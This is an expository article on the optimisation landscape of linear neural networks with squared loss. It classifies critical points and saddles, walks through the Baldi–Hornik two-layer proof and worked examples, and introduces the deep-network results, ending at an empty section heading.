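# Local minima and saddle points in linear networks: when a training problem has a benign landscape

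## What is being checked: local minima, saddles and linear networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to make a loss function as small as possible. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of examples. With the examples fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so it resembles a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height there. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction.

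A convex loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, so its surface is level only at the lowest height. Neural networks have nonconvex losses. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) notes that minimising a nonconvex function is NP-hard in general and gives two reasons. There may be many local minima of different heights, and even reaching a local minimum may be difficult because of saddle points, where the surface is level but a way down exists. Some nonconvex training problems have neither difficulty. Linear networks, which are neural networks without activation functions, are the simplest setting for studying when this is true and when it isn't.

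### Critical points and the Hessian

F(w) is the loss at weights w. The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of first partial derivatives. The Hessian ∇²F(w) is the symmetric matrix of second partial derivatives, and it measures curvature. For a direction d, dᵀ∇²F(w)d is the second derivative of F(w + td) at t = 0. A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian means the loss curves downward along the corresponding eigenvector.

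A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It is a global minimum if no other setting has a lower loss, and a local minimum if no nearby setting does. A bad local minimum, which many papers call spurious, is a local minimum that is not global. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, so there are settings with higher loss and settings with lower loss arbitrarily close to it.

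*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2022) divides saddles into strict and non-strict. A saddle is strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and non-strict otherwise. At a non-strict saddle, any descent appears only in the third-order or higher terms of the Taylor expansion. A second-order critical point is a critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so in the cases relevant here it is either a minimum or a non-strict saddle.

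The smallest linear network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its loss on a single training example with input 1 and target 1 is F(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², where a and b are the two weights. The gradient is (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)), which vanishes on the curve ab = 1 and at the origin. The loss is zero on the curve, so every point there is a global minimum. At the origin, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it. Its eigenvalues are +1 in the direction (1, −1) and −1 in the direction (1, 1), so the origin is a strict saddle. Along the second direction, where a = b = t, the loss is ½ − t² + ½t⁴, which falls as t moves away from zero.

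The function x² + y³ has a non-strict saddle at the origin. Its gradient (2x, 3y²) vanishes only there, and the Hessian at that point is diagonal with entries 2 and 0, so it has no negative eigenvalue. Yet the function is below zero whenever x = 0 and y is negative, so the origin is not a local minimum. At (0, −0.01) the gradient has size only 0.0003, whereas at the same distance from the origin along (1, 1) the gradient of ½(ab − 1)² has size about 0.01. Gradients this small are why non-strict saddles can slow gradient descent for a long time.

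The Hessian does not always distinguish a non-strict saddle from a minimum. The functions x² + y⁴ and x² + y³ have the same Hessian at the origin, but the origin is a global minimum of the first and a non-strict saddle of the second. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Chi, Lu and Chen, 2018) gives the usual tests. A critical point is a local minimum if all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, and it is not a minimum if any is negative, but the Hessian is inconclusive if the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Much of the work in this subject deals with the inconclusive case.

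### Linear networks

A linear network sends an input x to W_L⋯W₂W₁x, where each W is a matrix of weights. An ordinary network also applies a nonlinear activation function between successive matrices. The depth L is the number of weight matrices, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer. Layer counts differ between papers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, counts the input as a layer and so calls a network of depth two a three-layer network.

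The product W_L⋯W₁ is the end-to-end matrix, the linear map that the network computes. Let d₀ be the number of inputs, d_L the number of outputs, and d₁, …, d_{L−1} the widths of the hidden layers. The smallest of d₀, …, d_L is the bottleneck width r. The possible end-to-end matrices are exactly those of rank at most r (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019, *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*). If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, the network can represent every linear map.

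With the training inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the targets as the columns of Y, the squared loss is

F(W₁, …, W_L) = ‖W_L⋯W₁X − Y‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.

A linear network can be replaced by a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, acknowledge that such networks have few direct applications and describe them as toy models for the loss surfaces of deep networks. Achour and colleagues point to behaviour that linear and nonlinear networks share during training, namely long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss.

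The loss is nonconvex because the network, though linear in its inputs, is not linear in its weights, which multiply one another. Suppose a set of weights fits the data better than the zero map does. Flipping the signs of two of the matrices leaves the end-to-end matrix unchanged, and therefore the loss too. Halfway between the original weights and the flipped ones, both of those matrices are zero, so the network outputs zero and the loss is ‖Y‖², which is higher than at either end and so impossible for a convex function. In the small example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0, and their midpoint, the saddle at the origin, has loss ½. If all the matrices but one are fixed, however, the loss is ordinary least squares in the remaining one and therefore convex.

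The same multiplication produces infinitely many equivalent minima. For any invertible matrix D of the right size, replacing W₁ by DW₁ and W₂ by W₂D⁻¹ leaves W₂W₁ unchanged, and the same substitution works at every hidden layer. Global minima therefore form continuous families and are never isolated. On the curve ab = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 in the direction along the curve and a second eigenvalue a² + b². The second eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the loss can curve much more sharply around one set of weights than around another that computes the same function.

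These families may consist of several separate pieces, which Trager and colleagues counted. If the end-to-end matrix has the full rank r, the set of weights that produce it has 2ᵇ connected pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers of width exactly r. If its rank is lower, the set is connected. In the small example, b = 1. The solutions of ab = 1 form a hyperbola with two branches, and those of ab = 0 form a pair of crossing lines, which are connected. All the pieces have the same loss, so having many of them does no harm in itself.

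### The best low-rank approximation

A linear network's end-to-end matrix can be any matrix of rank at most r, so the lowest loss the network can reach is the lowest least-squares loss over all such matrices. Finding this minimum is called rank-constrained regression, and it has an explicit solution based on the singular value decomposition.

Every real matrix Q equals USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is zero except for diagonal entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values. Equivalently, Q is the sum of the rank-one pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th columns of U and V. The rank of Q is the number of positive singular values, and the squared Frobenius norm ‖Q‖² is the sum of their squares. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix to Q of rank at most r in this norm is the sum of the r pieces with the largest singular values. The squared error is the sum of the squares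 of the singular values left out, and this closest matrix is unique if σᵣ > σᵣ₊₁.

Landscape proofs must also account for the other critical points. Trager and colleagues prove a fuller version of the theorem for a matrix Q with m distinct, positive singular values. On the set of matrices of rank r, the squared distance to Q has one critical point for each way of choosing r of the m rank-one terms in Q's singular value decomposition. Only the critical point that uses the r terms with the largest singular values is a local minimum. At any other critical point, the number of independent downhill directions equals the number of pairs of one chosen and one omitted term in which the chosen term has the smaller singular value.

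Suppose the singular values are 3, 2 and 1 and r = 1. Keeping the piece with singular value 3 leaves a squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. Keeping the piece with singular value 2 leaves an error of 10 and one downhill direction, and keeping the piece with singular value 1 leaves an error of 13 and two downhill directions. Rotating u₂ towards u₁ and v₂ towards v₁ by the same angle θ, with the best scale at each angle, gives a path down from the second case. The squared error along this path is 14 − (2 + sin²θ)², which has negative curvature at θ = 0 and falls from 10 to 5 as θ goes from 0 to 90°. Many proofs about linear networks use this exchange of a weaker piece for a stronger one as their basic step.

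Real training data enter through X, and a change of variables removes it. If XXᵀ is invertible and P is its positive definite square root, then

‖WX − Y‖² = ‖WP − Q‖² + constant, with Q = YXᵀP⁻¹.

Multiplying by P does not change the rank, so the best W of rank at most r is the Eckart–Young approximation of Q, multiplied on the right by P⁻¹. The squared singular values of Q are the eigenvalues of YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ. This matrix appears in most theorems about linear networks, often with the assumption that its eigenvalues are distinct.

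This picture depends on the Frobenius norm. For 3×3 matrices of rank one, Trager and colleagues replaced the squared distance with other quadratic functions, obtained by a linear change of coordinates, and found several local minima for some targets. These functions are also convex, so convexity alone does not explain why the squared loss has a benign landscape under a rank constraint.

### Benign and partially benign landscapes

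A landscape is benign if every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict. It is partially benign if only one of these properties holds, so the term is of little use without naming which one. These definitions follow *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025), which gives examples from outside neural networks. Phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from the magnitudes of its measurements, has a benign landscape. In Tucker decomposition, a way of factoring multi-dimensional arrays, every local minimum is global, but this does not guarantee that every saddle is strict.

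Chi and colleagues work through a case that shows what a complete check looks like. They approximate a symmetric matrix M by a matrix of the form xxᵀ, with loss ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖². The gradient is (xxᵀ − M)x, so a critical point is either zero or an eigenvector of M, scaled so that its squared length is the eigenvalue. Take M with rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), whose eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. There are five critical points:

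| Critical point | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector for 1.5, either sign | 3 and 1 | global minimum |
| Eigenvector for 0.5, either sign | 1 and −1 | strict saddle |
| Zero | −0.5 and −1.5 | local maximum |

The landscape is benign despite its local maximum, because the loss curves downward there as well. Chi and colleagues do not distinguish local maxima from strict saddles. Under mild conditions on the data, linear networks with squared loss have no local maxima, and their landscape is benign exactly when every second-order critical point is a global minimum.

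Ge and colleagues, who introduced the strict saddle property, also required all eigenvalues of the Hessian to be positive at every local minimum. No linear network with a hidden layer can meet this requirement at a nonzero minimum, because neighbouring layers can be rescaled to offset each other without changing the loss, which gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue. Later authors dropped the requirement and kept the condition on saddles.

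Different ways of counting layers can also cause confusion. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, adopt the definitions of Chen and colleagues and report that linear networks with squared loss are benign up to three layers. They use Kawaguchi's way of counting, in which three layers means depth two, or two weight matrices. At depth three, the origin can be a non-strict saddle. For example, ½(abc − 1)² equals ½ − abc + ½(abc)², which has no second-order terms.

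### The saddle-point hypothesis of 2014 and 2015

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, small neural networks had a reputation for training unreliably, and many researchers blamed bad local minima. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that the real obstacle in large problems was saddle points. They drew on results about random Gaussian functions of many variables, in which a critical point far above the global minimum is exponentially likely to be a saddle. Intuitively, a local minimum needs upward curvature in every direction, and if the signs of the N Hessian eigenvalues were independent fair coin tosses, all would be positive with probability 2⁻ᴺ.

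To see whether neural networks behave like random functions, they trained a small network with one hidden layer on reduced versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image collections and used Newton's method to find critical points. Critical points with a higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues, as the theory predicted. However, the eigenvalues did not follow the predicted distribution, and many were near zero. This evidence from small networks was suggestive, but it could not rule out bad minima that the search had missed.

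Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to supply the missing theory. They wrote a network's output as a sum over all paths from input to output. They then assumed, among other simplifications, that every path receives its own independent random input and is active or inactive regardless of that input. Under these assumptions, the loss matches the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. In that model, the lowest critical values lie in a narrow band above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

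The authors called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Kawaguchi showed that the simplified loss does not depend on the targets Y, so it is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the calculation to other activation functions but still described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links between networks and spin glasses and uses spin-glass models only as a tractable setting for studying gradient descent.

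The hypothesis was never proved for real networks, but it made the absence of bad local minima seem worth proving. For linear networks, this can be proved without assuming random inputs or using an analogy to physics. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik had already done so in 1989 for linear networks with one hidden layer, under conditions on the data and the layer widths.

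## Two layers: finding and classifying every critical point

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described every critical point of the squared loss for a linear network with one hidden layer. Their method is still the usual way to show that a landscape is benign. It solves the gradient equations for all critical points, computes the loss at each one, and then looks for a way down from every critical point that is not a global minimum. For two layers, the whole argument is short enough to give in full, including the negative curvature that later authors added. The loss is

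F(W₁, W₂) = ½‖W₂W₁X − Y‖²,

where W₁ has size d₁ × d₀ and W₂ has size d₂ × d₁. The factor ½ only tidies the derivatives.

### Solving the gradient equations

Write W for the end-to-end matrix W₂W₁. At a critical point, the derivatives with respect to W₁ and W₂ both vanish:

W₂ᵀ(WX − Y)Xᵀ = 0,

(WX − Y)XᵀW₁ᵀ = 0.

Assume for now that XXᵀ is invertible. Least squares without a rank limit then has a single solution, W* = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and (WX − Y)Xᵀ equals (W − W*)XXᵀ. Cancelling XXᵀ from the W₁ equation leaves W₂ᵀ(W − W*) = 0, so the columns of W − W* are perpendicular to the column space of W₂. The columns of W lie inside that space, because W = W₂W₁. Therefore W is the orthogonal projection of W* onto it:

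W = ΠW*,

where Π is the matrix that projects onto the column space of W₂.

The W₂ equation limits which subspaces are possible. Multiplying it on the right by W₂ᵀ and substituting W = ΠW* gives

ΠΣΠ = ΣΠ, with Σ = W*XXᵀW*ᵀ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ.

The left side is symmetric, so ΣΠ is symmetric too, which means that ΣΠ = ΠΣ. Symmetric matrices that commute share an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors. Call these eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 be the corresponding eigenvalues of Σ. A projection has no eigenvalues other than 1 and 0, so Π keeps some of these eigenvectors and discards the rest. If J is the set of indices it keeps and U_J is the matrix with those eigenvectors as columns, then

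W = U_J U_Jᵀ W*.

This is the projection formula for critical points. The number of indices in J is the rank of W₂, so it is at most d₁.

The columns of W*X are the predictions of ordinary least squares. Since Σ = (W*X)(W*X)ᵀ, it is the covariance matrix of those predictions for centred data, up to a constant factor. At a critical point, the network computes the least-squares prediction and keeps only its components along some of the eigenvectors of Σ.

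The individual weight matrices are less constrained than their product. If W₂ has linearly independent columns, then W₂ = U_J D⁻¹ and W₁ = D U_Jᵀ W* for some invertible matrix D, and every choice of D gives a critical point. If the columns of W₂ are dependent, W₁ has more freedom, which the W₂ equation restricts. *Critical Points of Neural Networks* (Zhou and Liang, 2017) gives the general form for any data and any layer widths.

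### The loss at each critical point

Substituting the projection formula into the loss gives

F = ½(‖Y‖² − sum of λᵢ over i in J).

Each eigenvector that the network keeps lowers the loss by half its eigenvalue. The loss is lowest when the network keeps the eigenvectors with the d₁ largest eigenvalues, which matches the Eckart–Young solution of rank-constrained regression.

The loss can have many other critical values. For example, if a network has ten inputs, ten outputs and three hidden units, and the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct and positive, there are 120 ways to keep three eigenvectors and 56 ways to keep fewer. Therefore 176 different end-to-end matrices occur at critical points, and only one of them is optimal.

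A critical point can fail to be a global minimum in two ways. It may keep an eigenvector while discarding another with a larger eigenvalue, which Zhou and Liang call non-optimal order. Alternatively, it may keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues but too few of them, so that W₂ has a lower rank than it could and a positive eigenvalue is left out.

### Finding negative curvature

Now move the weights from (W₁, W₂) to (W₁ + tΔ₁, W₂ + tΔ₂). The end-to-end matrix becomes

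W + t(W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁) + t²Δ₂Δ₁.

Expanding the loss to second order in t shows that its second derivative at t = 0 is

‖(W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁)X‖² + 2⟨Δ₂Δ₁, (WX − Y)Xᵀ⟩,

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The squared norm cannot be negative, so any negative curvature must come from the inner product. That requires changing both matrices at once, which fits the fact that the loss is convex in each matrix separately.

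**A wrong choice of eigenvectors.** Suppose that W₂ has linearly independent columns and that J contains j but omits k, although λₖ > λⱼ. Baldi and Hornik tilted uⱼ slightly towards uₖ, replacing it in both weight matrices by (uⱼ + εuₖ)/√(1 + ε²). This lowers F by

½ε²(λₖ − λⱼ)/(1 + ε²),

so the point is not a local minimum. They stopped there, but their path also shows that the saddle is strict. At a critical point, the second derivative of the loss along a smooth path depends only on the Hessian and the path's initial direction. Here it equals λⱼ − λₖ, which is negative.

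Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele, in *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks*, reach the same number from the second-derivative formula. Their direction is

Δ₂ = uₖeᵀD⁻¹ and Δ₁ = D e uₖᵀW*,

where e is the unit vector that picks out the column of U_J containing uⱼ. The squared norm is then λⱼ + λₖ and the inner product term is −2λₖ.

**A missing rank.** Suppose instead that the columns of W₂ are linearly dependent, so that W₂a = 0 for some nonzero vector a. Let R = (WX − Y)Xᵀ. If R = 0, the network has already reached the unrestricted least-squares minimum, and the point is a global minimum. Otherwise R has a nonzero entry, say in row p and column q. Vidal and colleagues take

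Δ₂ = e_p aᵀ and Δ₁ = αa e_qᵀ,

where e_p and e_q are unit vectors and α is a number to be chosen. Because W₂a = 0, the term W₂Δ₁ vanishes, and the second derivative becomes

‖e_p aᵀW₁X‖² + 2α‖a‖²R_pq.

The squared norm does not depend on α, so the second derivative is negative when α has the opposite sign to R_pq and is large enough in magnitude.

In the network, *a* describes a combination of hidden units that has no effect on the output. The direction connects this combination to an input and an output between which some error remains. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) covers the case where W is already the best matrix of its own rank but the network could reach a higher rank. No exchange of eigenvectors lowers the loss in this case, but the point is still a strict saddle.

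If neither construction applies, then either J contains indices for the d₁ largest eigenvalues or R = 0, and in both cases the point is a global minimum. So every critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. This argument also holds when Σ has repeated or zero eigenvalues.

### A worked example

Let X be the 2×2 identity and Y = diag(3, 1), and give the network one hidden unit. Then W₂ is a column (a₁, a₂)ᵀ, W₁ is a row (b₁, b₂), and the loss is

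F = ½[(a₁b₁ − 3)² + (a₂b₂ − 1)² + (a₁b₂)² + (a₂b₁)²].

Here W* = diag(3, 1) and Σ = diag(9, 1). The single hidden unit can keep the eigenvector with eigenvalue 9, the one with eigenvalue 1, or neither. The table gives the Hessian eigenvalues for balanced factors, where W₁ and W₂ have the same length.

| End-to-end matrix | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 5 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | strict saddle |
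| diag(0, 1) | 4.5 | 4, 2, 0, −2 | strict saddle |
| diag(3, 0) | 0.5 | 6, 4, 2, 0 | global minimum |

At zero, the second-order part of the loss is −3a₁b₁ − a₂b₂, so the Hessian has eigenvalues ±3 and ±1. Moving along the direction with eigenvalue −3 increases a₁ and b₁ together, so their product starts to grow toward the larger entry of the target.

At diag(0, 1), take a = b = (0, 1). The Hessian's negative eigenvalue comes from the block for a₁ and b₁, which has 1 on the diagonal and −3 off it, so its eigenvalues are 4 and −2. The exchange direction from the general proof changes a₁ and b₁ in the ratio 1 to 3. The second derivative along it is 1 − 9 = −8, which becomes −0.8 after dividing by the direction's squared length of 10. The exchange direction therefore has negative curvature, but not the most negative curvature, which is −2.

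The Hessian of the loss has two negative eigenvalues at the zero matrix and only one at diag(0, 1). Baldi (1989), in *Linear Learning*, noted that saddles with a lower loss have fewer directions of escape, which could make them harder for gradient descent to leave.

The curvature also depends on how the network splits the end-to-end matrix between its layers. With a = (0, 10) and b = (0, 0.1), the end-to-end matrix is still diag(0, 1) and the loss is still 4.5, but the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is about −0.08 instead of −2. A more uneven split can bring this eigenvalue arbitrarily close to zero. So although every saddle is strict, no single negative number bounds the smallest eigenvalue from above at all of them.

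In *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, Lejay, Lenôtre and Toubra (2026) study a larger set that contains all the critical points. They call it the critical thalweg, after the geographers' word for the line along a valley floor. It consists of the matrices W that satisfy W = ΠW*, where Π projects onto the column space of W. Each such W is the best matrix for its own column space, even if a different column space would give a lower loss.

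In the example, the rank-one matrices in this set correspond to unit vectors (cos θ, sin θ), and the loss is 4.5 − 4cos²θ. The loss falls steadily from 4.5 at the saddle (θ = 90°) to 0.5 at the global minimum (θ = 0). In Lejay and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent quickly entered the thalweg and bypassed the critical points that were not minima.

### Who proved what

Baldi and Hornik considered networks with as many outputs as inputs and a hidden layer no wider than either. Assuming that XXᵀ and Σ are invertible and that Σ has distinct eigenvalues, they proved that the optimal end-to-end matrix is unique and that every critical point that does not produce this matrix is a saddle. They did not ask whether the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at those saddles.

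Kawaguchi answered that question in 2016 with a theorem that also covers deeper networks. For two layers and a hidden layer of any width, every saddle is strict if XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, Σ has distinct eigenvalues and there are no more outputs than inputs. A year later, Zhou and Liang proved the result on local minima without any conditions on the data or the widths. At each critical point that is not a global minimum, they found a small change of the weights that lowers the loss, but they did not show that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there.

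Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018), in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks*, proved both properties assuming only that XXᵀ is invertible. For critical points whose end-to-end matrix has less than the largest possible rank, they relied on a theorem of Nouiehed and Razaviyayn, which needs no assumptions on the data. For the others, they first added the penalty

(μ/4)‖W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁XXᵀW₁ᵀ‖²

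to the loss, with μ > 0. This penalty does not change the minimum value of the loss, and every critical point of the penalised loss is also a critical point of the original one. It removes the unevenly split critical points, which makes an explicit bound on the curvature possible. In the diag(3, 1) example, their bound guarantees an eigenvalue of −4/3 or lower at both saddles, where the true values are −3 and −2. Zhu and colleagues then showed that a direction of negative curvature at a balanced critical point can be converted into one for any other split of the same matrix, and so they could drop the penalty.

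| Result | Conditions for two layers | Every local minimum global | Every saddle strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | XXᵀ and Σ invertible, distinct eigenvalues, equal numbers of inputs and outputs, hidden layer no wider | yes | not addressed |
| Kawaguchi | XXᵀ and XYᵀ of full rank, distinct eigenvalues, no more outputs than inputs | yes | yes |
| Zhou and Liang | none | yes | not addressed |
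| Zhu and colleagues | XXᵀ invertible | yes | yes |

Lejay and colleagues also assume only that XXᵀ is invertible, which for two layers is no weaker than what Zhu and colleagues needed. The proof by Lejay and colleagues differs in using explicit paths instead of Hessians. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026), which studies how deep linear networks pick up features as a regulariser varies, takes it as established that networks with one hidden layer have no non-strict saddles.

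### What each assumption does

Baldi and Hornik called their assumptions "by no means restrictive", since random matrices satisfy them with probability one and a tiny perturbation of the data can restore them. But a strict saddle can become non-strict in the limit as the perturbation shrinks to zero, because a sequence of negative eigenvalues can converge to zero. The exceptional cases therefore need their own proof, and some are common in practice.

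If all eigenvalues of Σ are distinct, each eigenvector is unique up to sign, so there are only finitely many possible projections Π. If an eigenvalue is repeated, the range of Π can contain any subspace of its eigenspace, and the optimal end-to-end matrix may not be unique. For the target diag(2, 2) with one hidden unit, for example, every matrix 2uuᵀ with u a unit vector is a global minimum with loss 2. The landscape is still benign. Π commutes with Σ, so the two share an eigenbasis, and the exchange argument works in that basis.

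If the cross-covariance XYᵀ has rank d₂, then Σ is invertible and all its eigenvalues are positive, so every eigenvector that the network leaves out adds to the loss. Baldi and Hornik used this condition to handle missing rank. They perturbed the incoming weights of the idle hidden units until W₁ had full rank, which did not change the loss. For such a W₁, the loss is strictly convex in W₂, and a small change in W₂ lowers it. This rules out a local minimum, but it does not show that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at the original point.

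Zhu and colleagues pointed out that the condition fails in a natural setting. If a network with a narrow hidden layer generated the targets, so that Y = W₂*W₁*X and d₁ < d₂, then Σ has rank at most d₁ and is not invertible. Without the condition, a global minimum can have a lower rank than the network allows. For example, a network with two hidden units fits the target diag(3, 0) exactly with a rank-one matrix.

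The sets of saddles can also become larger. With the target diag(3, 0) and one hidden unit, W₂ = 0 and W₁ = (0, t) is a critical point for every t. With diag(3, 1), the only critical point with W₂ = 0 is the origin. These saddles are all strict, though the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises from −3 at t = 0 to about −0.09 at t = 10.

The input covariance XXᵀ is assumed to be invertible, so W* is unique and XXᵀ can be cancelled in the proof. This condition fails whenever there are fewer training examples than inputs, or when some inputs are linear combinations of others. Zhu and colleagues left the non-invertible case to future work, and Vidal and colleagues considered its critical points difficult to characterise in the same way. Zhou and Liang had characterised them using a pseudoinverse instead of the inverse, but had not established strictness.

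A change of variables extends the theorem of Zhu and colleagues to training data whose input covariance is not invertible. The loss depends on W₁ only through its effect on vectors in the span of the training inputs. Let the columns of V be an orthonormal basis of that span. As a function of W₁V and W₂, the loss is that of a two-layer network with fewer inputs and an invertible input covariance, so the theorem applies. The rest of W₁ does not affect the loss, so it adds zero eigenvalues to the Hessian without removing any negative ones. Two-layer linear networks with squared loss and no penalty therefore have a benign landscape for all training data and layer widths.

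### Linear autoencoders and principal components

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, usually through a narrow hidden layer that forces it to compress the data. For a linear autoencoder, Y = X, so W* is the identity, Σ = XXᵀ, and the projection formula becomes W = U_J U_Jᵀ. At every critical point, the network projects its input onto the span of some eigenvectors of XXᵀ. These are also eigenvectors of the data covariance if the data have mean zero.

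At the global minimum, these are the eigenvectors with the d₁ largest eigenvalues. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data by the directions in which they vary most, selects the same eigenvectors. The saddles correspond to worse sets of directions. The two data points (3, 0) and (0, 1), left uncentred for simplicity, give Σ = diag(9, 1). With one hidden unit, the critical losses are again 5, 4.5 and 0.5. As Baldi and Hornik mention, Bourlard and Kamp had analysed linear autoencoders with the singular value decomposition in 1988, but did not describe the rest of the landscape.

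A trained autoencoder finds the span of the leading principal components but generally not the components themselves. Its hidden units compute D U_Jᵀx for an input x, and the loss is the same for every invertible D. The hidden activities are the principal components only if D is the identity or a matrix that just reorders them or changes their signs. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end at a D that looks random. They thought this explained why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with principal component analysis, and why the work in those simulations seemed spread evenly over the hidden units. Weight decay, covered in a later section, reduces the freedom in D.

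### Autoregressive models that estimate hidden states

In *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied the theorem to time series. They considered a linear dynamical system, such as a simplified model of an aircraft, whose internal state is hidden from an observer who sees only noisy measurements and the control signals. If the system's equations are known, the Kalman filter gives the best linear estimate of the state. They asked whether a network could learn the same estimates from the measurements and control signals alone.

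Their network takes a window of past measurements and control signals as input and predicts the next few measurements. It has one hidden layer and no activation functions, so the loss has the form ½‖W₂W₁X − Y‖², up to a constant factor. To use the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, they had to show that the input covariance is invertible. Random noise and random control signals excite the system in every direction, so if the recording is long enough, the covariance is invertible with high probability, which makes the landscape benign.

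They also proved that, at the global minimum, the hidden activities approximate the Kalman filter's estimates up to an invertible linear transformation. The error shrinks as the recording gets longer. The transformation is undetermined in the same way as the matrix D in an autoencoder.

The statistical theorems concern weights with bounded norms, but the known guarantees that gradient descent reaches a global minimum apply to unconstrained problems. Sattar and colleagues leave the constrained case open. Their experiments used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with weight decay in place of the bound.

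The networks nevertheless recovered the states well. After a linear transformation, the hidden activities explained on average at least 99.8% of the variance of the Kalman estimates for randomly generated systems with four state variables. They explained about 99% for a simulated underwater vehicle and 98% for an aircraft, but only 82 to 84% for one of the aircraft's ten state variables.

The experiments showed less clearly how many hidden units to use. The average training loss was 310 with one hidden unit and lowest, at 0.618, with four, the true number of state variables. But it was 0.621 with seven, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.04. The average loss also rose from 0.67 with two units to 0.72 with three, although widening the hidden layer cannot raise the global minimum on the same data. Differences between the recordings may explain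 this, or training may have stopped short of the minimum in some runs.

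## Three or more layers: showing that every local minimum is global

Baldi and Hornik conjectured in the same 1989 paper that the main features of the two-layer landscape carry over to linear networks with several hidden layers. In 2012, Pierre Baldi and Zhiqin Lu proved one of these features, that the loss is convex in each weight matrix when the others stay fixed. The harder part, that every local minimum is global, remained open until Kawaguchi proved it in 2016 under some conditions on the data. By 2019 there was a proof for squared loss with no conditions on the data, the depth or the widths.

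### Why the two-layer result does not simply carry over

A short argument supports the conjecture but does not prove it. If we cut the network at its narrowest layer, we can write its map as AB, where A is the product of the matrices after the cut and B is the product of those before it. Every pair of matrices of the right sizes can occur as A and B, so the deep network computes the same maps as a two-layer network with weights A and B. The two-layer loss has no bad local minima, and this suggests that the deep loss has none either.

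Kawaguchi showed that this reasoning is incomplete. A local minimum has a loss no higher than that of *nearby* weights, and a small change in A may require a large change in the weights that produce it. Suppose A = W₃W₂ with W₃ = (1, 0)ᵀ and W₂ = 0, so A is zero. Small changes to the weights turn W₃ into (1 + a, b)ᵀ and W₂ into c, which gives A = (c(1 + a), cb)ᵀ. The second entry is much smaller than the first unless both are zero, so no small change to the weights produces (0, ε)ᵀ, however small ε > 0 is. If the two-layer loss falls only in that direction, the deep network might be stuck at a point where the two-layer network is not.

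Nouiehed and Razaviyayn (2018), in *Learning Deep Models*, describe this using local openness. Matrix multiplication is locally open at a set of weights if small changes in the factors can produce every small change in the product that the layer widths allow. Where this holds, a local minimum over the weights is also a local minimum over end-to-end matrices. They proved that it holds wherever the end-to-end matrix has the largest possible rank, which is the bottleneck width r. The difficulty can therefore arise only at weights whose product has a lower rank.

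### Kawaguchi's theorem

Kawaguchi made the same assumptions for deeper networks as for two layers: XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, the matrix Σ from the two-layer analysis has distinct eigenvalues, and there are no more outputs than inputs. Under these assumptions, for squared loss and any layer widths, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle.

The proof depends on the rank of W_{L−1}⋯W₂, the product of all the matrices except the first and last. If this rank equals the smallest hidden width, a critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue is a global minimum. If the rank is lower, checking the Hessian is not enough, because a deep network can have non-strict saddles, where the Hessian also has no negative eigenvalue. Kawaguchi then changes the weight matrices slightly, one after another, to raise the rank of the products without changing the loss.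 The rank is then high enough for a separate argument to show that a local minimum must be global.

### Weaker conditions on the data

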